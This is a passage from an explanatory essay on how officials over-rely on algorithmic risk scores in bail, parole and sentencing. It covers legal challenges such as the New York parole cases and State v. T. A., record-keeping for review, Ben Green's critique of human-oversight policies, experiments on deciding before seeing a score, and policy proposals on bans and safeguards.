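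Such a review could establish that over-reliance was likely in that office. This might be enough to fine a company or criticise a police force, but a defendant also has to connect the over-reliance to their own case. They may be unable to pay for the expert, which is one reason Fair Trials wants suspects to have effective access to technical specialists.

### A refusal in an English prison

Mr K, an invented prisoner, asks to move from a closed English prison to an open one. Software rates his risk of absconding as high because it has attached another man's escape to his record. The official in charge, Ms Lane, looks at the rating for 30 seconds and refuses. Mr K receives a letter that says only that he presents "an unacceptable risk of absconding".

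Mr K's case could stall here because he doesn't know that a rating exists. Fair Trials cites a report that Durham police did not tell suspects that HART had assessed them. The UK's 2025 rules require notice of a significant decision taken without meaningful human involvement. But if the prison believes that Ms Lane's involvement was meaningful, it will send no such notice, and Mr K can't dispute that belief because he won't know about it. Fair Trials would avoid this problem by requiring notice whenever an automated system may have influenced a criminal justice decision, even if a human made it.

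If Mr K's solicitor guesses that the prison used software and asks for the details, the list of recorded facts would help most, because Mr K could see at once that it wrongly includes an escape. *Arguing the Algorithm* (Adler, Picard and Flood, 2020) advises American defence lawyers to demand much more, including every factor the developers tested, why they kept or dropped each one, how they set the weights, and what evidence supports the cut-offs.

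Without the weights, Mr K can prove that the escape on his record isn't his, but not that it made any difference. The prison can reply that he would have been rated high-risk anyway. The prison could settle the point by running the tool again with the correct record, without revealing the formula.

Adler and colleagues also want lawyers to use a tool's error figures in argument. In the data behind the PSA, 92% of the people flagged for violence were not arrested for a violent crime before trial. A defendant can cite that figure, but a prosecutor can reasonably answer that flagged people were about four times as likely to face such an arrest as people without the flag (8% against 2%).

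Suspects detained in an EU country may have a stronger right than Mr K to see the score. A 2012 EU directive gives them access to documents essential to challenging the lawfulness of their detention. Fair Trials notes that the directive has no explicit exception to this right. A court would still have to decide that the score, or the method behind it, was essential.

Mr K could next complain that the letter doesn't explain the refusal. He might well succeed, but the prison could then send a longer letter with the same answer.

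His last route is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best decision. Kazim and Tomlinson identify several existing English grounds that might catch automation bias, though courts had not yet applied them to it when they wrote in 2023. Applied to Mr K, they might work like this:

| Ground of review | Mr K's argument | What he would need |
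|---|---|---|
| Error of fact | The rating counted an escape that wasn't his | The tool's inputs |
| Ignoring a relevant consideration | Ms Lane overlooked his years of good behaviour | Proof that she didn't consider them |
| Duty of inquiry | She didn't learn enough about him before deciding | A record of what she read |
| Fettering of discretion, or treating a policy or someone else's view as binding | She refuses everyone with a high rating | Her decisions in other cases |

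The error of fact is Mr K's best argument, because the court can correct it without asking why Ms Lane missed it. If the escape had been real and she had followed the rating without thinking, he would probably have to rely on the other three. Kazim and Tomlinson expect the best evidence of automation bias to be data on how often officials depart from a system's prompts, but they warn that public bodies may not collect this data, record it in enough detail or make it public. Without the false escape, Mr K's case would most likely fail for lack of such data.

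### Appeals that succeeded

No court seems to have changed an outcome on appeal between 2016 and 2026 because an official had ignored, or never received, a compulsory warning about a risk tool. Courts have changed outcomes because officials breached a duty to give reasons, most clearly in New York, where the Parole Board must explain any refusal of parole that departs from a prisoner's COMPAS scores.

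In *Green v Towns* (2024), the Supreme Court, New York County, a trial-level court despite its name, set aside the Board's refusal to release Yvette Green, who was serving 25 years to life for murder. Her risk scores were low, and a commissioner had told her at the interview, "I'm glad to see that". The Board then wrote that it departed from the scores, "particularly felony violence, arrest and criminal involvement", but didn't explain why. The judge ordered a new hearing, partly because of this failure. The Board had to disclose everything it had considered, and either grant parole or give an individualised reason for each scale it departed from. The ruling came more than 21 months after the refusal.

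Delay can threaten a case. George Hill challenged a January 2019 refusal of parole, but the Board refused him again in April 2020 and argued that his challenge no longer mattered. In *Hill v New York State Bd. of Parole* (2020), the Supreme Court, New York County, rejected that argument because the same problem could recur and keep escaping review. It ordered a new interview, partly because the Board had not explained why it departed from his low scores. The Board had also relied on letters opposing his release without showing them to him.

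A new interview doesn't guarantee better reasons. In September 2024 the Board's appeals unit found that the Board had not adequately explained its refusal to release Susan Cobaugh, and ordered another interview. The Board refused her again in November. A commissioner had acknowledged that she scored low in every category, but the written decision discussed only her risk of absconding, which it based on her having left the state after a murder more than twenty years earlier.

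In *Matter of Cobaugh v New York State Bd. of Parole* (2025), a judge of the Supreme Court, New York County, ordered yet another interview, before different commissioners. The Board had suggested issuing a more detailed decision instead, but the judge declined because the interview itself had focused almost entirely on the crime. A new interview seems the right remedy when the fault lies in how officials reached a decision, since the Board would otherwise only have defended the same decision more fully. The judge added that the new panel might still refuse parole.

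Higher courts have also intervened. *Denial of Parole Was Irrational, Supreme Court Reversed (Second Dept)* (New York Appellate Digest, 2018) summarises a case in which an appeal court overturned the refusal of parole to a man who had committed murder at 17 and whom COMPAS rated low risk. The court stressed, however, that courts review such decisions narrowly. *NY appeals court reverses sex offender risk ruling* (Loudon, 2025) reports that another court rescinded a woman's risk level partly because the judge had not explained it. The prosecution had also never asked for that ruling.

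The prisoners in the parole cases wanted the Board to give COMPAS more weight. Their cases show that courts can enforce a duty to explain why a decision is harsher than a score suggests, which is half of the asymmetric rule that Fair Trials proposed, but not that courts can detect when an official trusts a high score too much.

The closest example of that is *State v. T. A.* (2021), a Wisconsin Court of Appeals case about a teenager the court called Tanner. After he pleaded no contest to a sexual assault, a judge suspended a requirement that he register as a sex offender. At a later hearing on whether to end the suspension, two county witnesses misread his score of 52% on a risk checklist for young offenders. One said it meant "nearly a half and half chance" of reoffending, and the other said it meant he was more likely to reoffend than not. The percentage described how he had scored on the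 checklist, not his probability of reoffending. The judge called his risk level a "red flag" and made him register for 15 years.

Tanner had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the information was wrong and that the judge had actually relied on it. He proved both with the help of a psychologist and the two witnesses, who admitted their mistake. The state then had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the judge would have made the same decision anyway. The judge said the error had not significantly changed his view, but the appeal court held that such assurances did not bind it and ordered a new hearing.

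In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had accepted a similar assurance, probably because Eric Loomis had not proved any mistake in his score. A defendant who finds a false input or a clear misreading therefore has a much better chance than one who argues that the judge trusted an accurate score too much. Tanner was also lucky that the witnesses misread the score aloud at a transcribed hearing. If the judge had made the same mistake silently, Tanner might never have known.

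### Records that would make review possible

An explanation of the algorithm would have been little use to Mr K, whose problems were a false entry and an official who didn't check it. In 2021 the researchers Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh proposed that organisations make the whole decision process reviewable, including the human parts, instead of concentrating on explaining the model. Fair Trials supports a narrower kind of audit, in which an independent person can repeat the system's steps and reach the same output. An auditor could reproduce Mr K's rating this way without learning what Ms Lane did with it.

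To review her part, someone would need records like these:

| Record | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The output as shown, with the facts behind it | Wrong or missing information | The official may not have noticed all of it |
| Files opened, and for how long | Whether the official looked beyond the score | An open file isn't necessarily a read one |
| Any provisional decision made before seeing the score | Whether the score changed the official's mind | The official may have stuck to a bad first view |
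| How often each official overrules the tool, and in which direction | Routine agreement or selective reliance | A good tool also produces high agreement |

Suppose the records show that Ms Lane opened no other file on Mr K and followed 298 of her last 300 high ratings. A reviewer could give 60 of those 300 cases, without the ratings, to experienced colleagues. If the colleagues would have approved 15 of the moves and she had approved none, the prison would need to explain the difference. The colleagues' answers might be wrong, but they would provide the second procedure that Laux and Ruschemeier say is the only available test.

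A log that covers only disagreements with the AI, like the one Avon and Somerset Police reportedly kept, can discourage officials from disagreeing. Software that automatically logged every decision would create the same kind of entry whether an official agreed or disagreed.

The software could replace names with codes so that managers couldn't search the log for people who often disagreed. An independent auditor could hold the key and release it only when a court needed it. Time stamps would probably become less informative once officials knew that someone was checking them, because officials might learn to leave a file open for five minutes before clicking.

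The records also have to be kept until the dispute is over. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, organisations that use these systems will have to keep the automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the logs were kept for only six months, a prisoner who waited as long as Yvette Green for a ruling could find that they had been deleted well over a year earlier. For decisions about liberty, an appropriate period should last at least until the time for any challenge has run out.

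Lawmakers could also extend the approach in Tanner's case to missing records. If an authority failed to keep a legally required record, it would have to prove that the official had considered more than the score. Authorities would object that a clerical failure could then undo a sound decision. But the usual remedy would be a fresh decision, not automatic release, and only the authority could have kept the record.

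## Whether procedural safeguards are enough

A new hearing can correct one decision, but it leaves the risk score in use for the next defendant. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules about how officials handle algorithms can do harm, because they make a poor tool look safe. He was writing about human oversight in general, but much of his criticism applies to the four safeguards Fair Trials proposed.

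### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, bills and policy documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

Green begins with the premise that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it expects better predictions than its staff make. It then asks the same staff to notice when the predictions are wrong, which can be harder than making a prediction unaided. Green cites a study of London police who used live face recognition and believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. He also cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and lay people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. An official affected in this way might reject a particular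 score and still think too little about how much the defendant is to blame.

Green argues that requiring people to oversee AI gives false assurance if they can't do it. Allegheny County said that its child welfare tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their discretion. This claim had some basis, since staff often departed from faulty scores. But none of the policies Green examined requires an agency to check, before adopting a tool, whether its staff can do this.

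The false assurance then helps agencies to justify unreliable tools. Green thinks that if officials must often overrule a tool, the agency should fix it or stop using it. The assurance also shifts blame from the managers and companies responsible for the tool to the staff who use it. For example, Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when people raised concerns, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review.

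The argument's first premise is stronger than the evidence supports. Most people in these studies oversee algorithms badly, but about one in ten of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did better than the tool, and Green accepts that better design could probably improve oversight somewhat. A safeguard that catches a third of wrong scores is worth having if officials are going to use the tool anyway, but it is a poor reason to introduce the tool. Green also gives examples of false assurance but does not measure how often a promise of oversight persuaded an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have refused.

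### Testing the official and the tool together

Green would make agencies justify a tool in writing before they use it, and then obtain public approval. Some uses would be ruled out from the start because they violate basic rights. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
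|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mostly decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Sentencing clearly belongs in the right-hand column, but bail may not, at least in the mid-Atlantic city where the law lets judges consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests. Green's scheme could therefore give a trustworthy algorithm more power over bail there than judges now allow it, and critics of risk scores may object to that.

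Before an agency adopts an algorithm for officials to work with, Green wants researchers to test how people and the algorithm perform together. They would first test lay people, which is quick and cheap, and then the officials who would use the tool. The agency could adopt the tool only if the results suggested that decisions would improve and that officials could provide the oversight expected of them. It would also have to keep monitoring how officials use the tool, because this can change over time.

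Testing the algorithm alone would not show whether it improves judges' decisions. Suppose that in 100 cases a tool makes 20 mistakes, judges without its advice make 30, and judges with its advice make 31. Giving judges the tool would not reduce their mistakes, even though it is more accurate than they are.

The Dane County trial is close to the test Green has in mind, except that it took place in real hearings. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors when the judge saw the PSA, so by Green's standard the county would not have had enough evidence to adopt it.

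For the second stage, public approval, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use and get the city council's approval.

The main practical difficulty is agencies' limited capacity to evaluate AI. According to *AI in Criminal Justice*, a paper on Stanford Law School's website, most won't be able to assemble a team with the range of skills needed. Companies market their products directly to practitioners, who mostly lack the time and expertise to evaluate them independently. A state could run tests for its smaller courts and police forces, but Green himself notes that officials' responses depend on local arrangements.

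Public approval could also create the false assurance that Green criticises. A city councillor may be no better at judging a validation study than a custody sergeant is at judging a score, and a police chief could later say that the council had approved the tool.

### What the safeguards offer besides accuracy

Green mostly judges oversight by whether it improves decisions overall, but defendants have other interests too. Green and Chen note in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* that fair procedure requires decisions to be consistent, correctable and ethical as well as accurate.

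Intelligible outputs and individualised reasons help most with correcting mistakes. Tanner, the Wisconsin teenager, won a new hearing because he could show that witnesses had misread his score. That would have mattered to him even if transparency did not improve judges' decisions on average. Someone facing prison also has a claim to know why, whether or not writing the explanation makes the judge more careful.

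The rule on easier overruling can still be justified if Green's first premise is true, but for a different reason. As the Broward County example illustrated, the rule can do more good than harm even if officials are poor at spotting errors, provided a needless detention is bad enough compared with a rearrest.

The safeguards can also protect people in courts that adopted a tool years ago, where it is too late for a test before adoption. If staff give proper reasons and keep proper records, researchers can use both for the monitoring that Green wants.

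Warnings are the hardest of the four safeguards to defend on these grounds. The Wisconsin warnings did not change participants' bail decisions, and a defendant gains little from knowing that the judge has read a list of warnings. At most, the defence lawyer may be able to use the list.

This defence doesn't remove Green's worry about legitimacy, since an agency could cite all four safeguards to justify buying a bad tool. Legislators could address that by requiring the safeguards wherever officials use scores, while making agencies justify the tool on separate evidence.

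### Deciding before seeing the score

In 2019 Green and Chen tested whether people do better if they make up their minds before seeing a risk score. Their 1,156 lay participants each estimated the risk that 40 defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial. The researchers scored each estimate as:

*accuracy = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the person missed court or was rearrested, and 0 if not. An estimate of 80% for someone who was rearrested therefore earns 0.96, and the same estimate for someone who was not earns 0.36. The averages were:

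| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No risk score | 0.750 |
| Risk score, then the true outcome after each estimate | 0.751 |
| Risk score from the start | 0.774 |
| Risk score only after making their own estimate | 0.782 |
| (The risk score by itself) | 0.803 |

Participants who made their own estimate before seeing the tool's score did best. They closed about 60% of the gap between unaided participants and the tool, compared with 46% for those who saw the score from the start. But the improvement is small in absolute terms. About 32% of the defendants missed court or were rearrested, so a participant who answered 30% for every defendant would have scored about 0.78.

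Having participants make their own estimate before seeing the score had a more impressive effect on racial disparities. Participants tended to go above the score for black defendants and below it for white ones. The gap was 2.3 percentage points when they saw the score from the start and 0.6 when they estimated first. Green and Chen also report an 81.5% fall in the difference between black and white defendants in how much high scores raised estimates. That result is less secure because, for participants who estimated first, they measured the increase from each person's own first estimate, so the measure would miss any racial bias already in that estimate.

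The poor result for feedback, which sounds like good training, supports Green's demand for testing. When participants were told how each case turned out, many moved towards estimates of 0% or 100% after the first outcome, as if they had to guess yes or no. A court that wants to show judges the results of their decisions would probably do better to report totals than individual cases.

These averages don't show what happens when a tool is plainly wrong. Ujué Agudo and colleagues tested that in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, using a procedure modelled on RisCanvi, which estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials see its rating and then confirm or change it. They reportedly disagree only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the people it rates high-risk go on to reoffend.

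In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave its own assessment, which in the third case contradicted the statements. Half the participants judged each case before they saw the AI's assessment and half afterwards. In the third case, the shares who gave the right answer were:

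| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, without the AI's assessment on screen | 66% | 37% |
| Response when asked to confirm or change the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |

Judging before seeing the AI's advice clearly protected people's own judgments. Most of that advantage disappeared once they saw the wrong advice, and the remaining difference of nine percentage points was not statistically significant. In a second experiment with 260 people, the two groups did almost equally badly after seeing the advice, with 31% of one group and 30% of the other right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

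In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 participants ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong advice, while 58 gave the right answer. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", so the advice seems mainly to have made people unsure, but a bail judge who is unsure still has to release or detain.

The participants in both studies were lay people, and judging guilt from witness statements is different from forecasting behaviour. Still, the results suggest that deciding before seeing the AI's output can improve the average decision without protecting much against a wrong score. Agudo and colleagues would let the human decide, use AI only as a second opinion, and have another person or a committee resolve disagreements. Courts could hardly afford that for every case, but they could reserve it for cases where a judge provisionally decides on release and then wants to detain after seeing the score.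 These would probably be a small share.

### Using scores only to reduce punishment

The asymmetric rule lets officials use an unfavourable score but makes it easier to reject. A stricter rule would give unfavourable scores no effect at all. *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article on sentencing in Virginia, describes one in the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws drafted by the American Law Institute for states to adopt. Since 2017 the Code has directed sentencing commissions to develop tools that identify offenders who pose an "unusually low risk". A judge may then give these offenders a community sentence or a shorter prison term.

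The theory behind this comes from the criminologist Norval Morris, who argued that what offenders deserve should set the maximum punishment, and that other considerations, including risk, may influence the sentence below that limit. A formula's prediction of future crime could then not raise a sentence above what the offender deserves.

Virginia's diversion scheme works this way on paper, because a higher score leaves the ordinary guideline sentence in place. The sentencing commission chose the cut-off to divert a quarter of eligible offenders, so the line between "low" and "higher" risk reflects a target for prison numbers. Still, *Assessing Risk* found that 12% of low-risk drug offenders were convicted of another felony within three years of release, compared with 44% of the others.

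Judges can draw conclusions from the absence of a favourable score. If half the drug offenders in a court are low-risk, the average reconviction rate is 28%. A judge who sees that a defendant didn't qualify for diversion can infer a rate of 44% and may pass a harsher sentence. Judges in Virginia did become harsher towards people with high scores, which cancelled out the fall in incarceration. Hiding the score from the judge wouldn't prevent this inference, because the missing recommendation gives the same information.

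One-way use can also distribute leniency unfairly. Virginia's tool for larceny takes account of age and gender, so a young man may go to prison for a theft that would get an older woman with the same record a community sentence. He could reasonably object, even though in principle his sentence is no longer than it would have been without the tool.

Using the tool to release people before any pretrial hearing may keep unfavourable scores out of the judge's reasoning more effectively. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* says it might be reasonable to use scores for automatic release, but not to detain anyone automatically without a prompt individual hearing. The judge at that hearing would know that the defendant hadn't qualified for automatic release, but this would reveal less about the score if the scheme also excluded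 people for other reasons, such as the type of charge.

Favourable scores are useful only if judges have alternatives to jail. *Assessing Risk* reports that low-risk offenders had a 44% chance of a sentence without jail in the parts of Virginia with the fewest treatment services, and a 71% chance in those with the most.

### Prohibition

Some critics think no procedure makes risk scores acceptable in decisions about liberty. The Center for Justice Innovation reports that its working group of criminal justice and technology leaders thought it crucial to keep AI out of decisions that could drastically change someone's life. Speaking about depriving people of liberty, one member, Sara Friedman of the Council of State Governments Justice Center, said the system "shouldn't be using AI to do this". Fair Trials, which proposed the four safeguards, later came to favour a ban.

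The EU's AI Act contains a narrower ban on predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. Unlike in the rules on automated decisions, "solely" here refers to the basis of the prediction, so on a plain reading a police force can't make a prohibited prediction lawful by having an officer sign it.

The force may be able to avoid the ban by adding other facts. A system that picks out likely burglars from their debts and family background would be prohibited, while one that helps detectives assess a suspect whom witnesses saw at the scene would not. HART is harder to classify because it rated people whom police had already arrested, but predicted future offending rather than assessing the evidence about the arrest. Scores for convicted people probably fall outside the ban if they also take account of the proven offence, and simple points tables may not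 count as AI under the Act. Most tools that judges and parole boards now use would therefore probably not be banned.

The case for a wider ban is strongest where the objection isn't about accuracy. Green argues that no amount of oversight could remove the injustice of police face recognition, since a more accurate system would still extend surveillance. But he thinks governments would be unwise to reject algorithms altogether.

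A ban on risk scores would leave judges to make the same predictions unaided, and Angelova and colleagues found that most judges in one city predicted worse than the tool when they overruled it. That is a good reason to hesitate before banning them, but a weaker one in a place like Dane County, where judges with the tool did no better than judges without it. The Partnership on AI adds that the fairest comparison is with other possible reforms, not only with the courts as they are. If a county could reduce missed hearings as much by giving people lifts to court, it would have little reason to accept the risks of scoring them.

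A total ban would also end uses that help defendants, including diversion schemes like Virginia's. Banning scores only as grounds for detention or a longer sentence would preserve these uses, though judges could still draw their own conclusions from a missing recommendation.

### Where policy bodies stand

Two recent sets of proposals focus more on whether an agency should adopt a tool than on how an official handles its output. The first, *Principles for the Use of AI in Criminal Justice* (2025), comes from a task force set up to develop standards by the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan American policy organisation. It says that AI must demonstrably outperform the alternatives or match them at lower cost, and calls for binding rules to ensure democratic control before and during use. Both demands are close to Green's.

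*AI in our Justice System*, a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE (2025), proposes two requirements. Any use of AI should aim to improve access to justice, fair and lawful decision-making, or openness to scrutiny. Everyone involved must also act responsibly, which includes pausing, redesigning or stopping a project if it poses significant risks to human rights or the rule of law.

The four safeguards compare with these proposals as follows:

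| Safeguard | Council on Criminal Justice's 2025 principles | JUSTICE's two requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Partly: public documentation of limitations, and training for operators | No specific duty to warn, but a duty to identify risks |
| Intelligible outputs | Partly: operators must have enough training to understand the system | No specific duty, though openness to scrutiny is a goal |
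| Individualised reasons | Left out | No specific duty |
| Easier overruling of unfavourable scores | Left out | No specific duty |

JUSTICE calls its framework "deliberately simple" and plans more detailed versions for each area of law, so it may add specific duties for criminal cases. The framework's obligation to stop a harmful project already goes further than any of the four safeguards, although someone would have to decide which risks are "significant".

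The Council's principles call for proportionally more oversight of complex AI than of simple checklists. That makes sense for auditors, who can check a points table more easily than a neural network. It does less to prevent over-reliance, because a judge can give too much weight to a PSA score even though the arithmetic behind it is simple.

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (March 2026) turns the task force's principles into practical steps for agencies. It says that operators should keep clear authority to override AI recommendations. It also includes a protocol for prohibited systems and an assessment of whether people can interpret a system. The authority to override is only a start, since officials nearly always have it already.

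In September, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applied the framework to hypothetical uses of AI by police, public defenders and prisons. The prison case concerns classification tools, the most similar of the three uses to risk scores.
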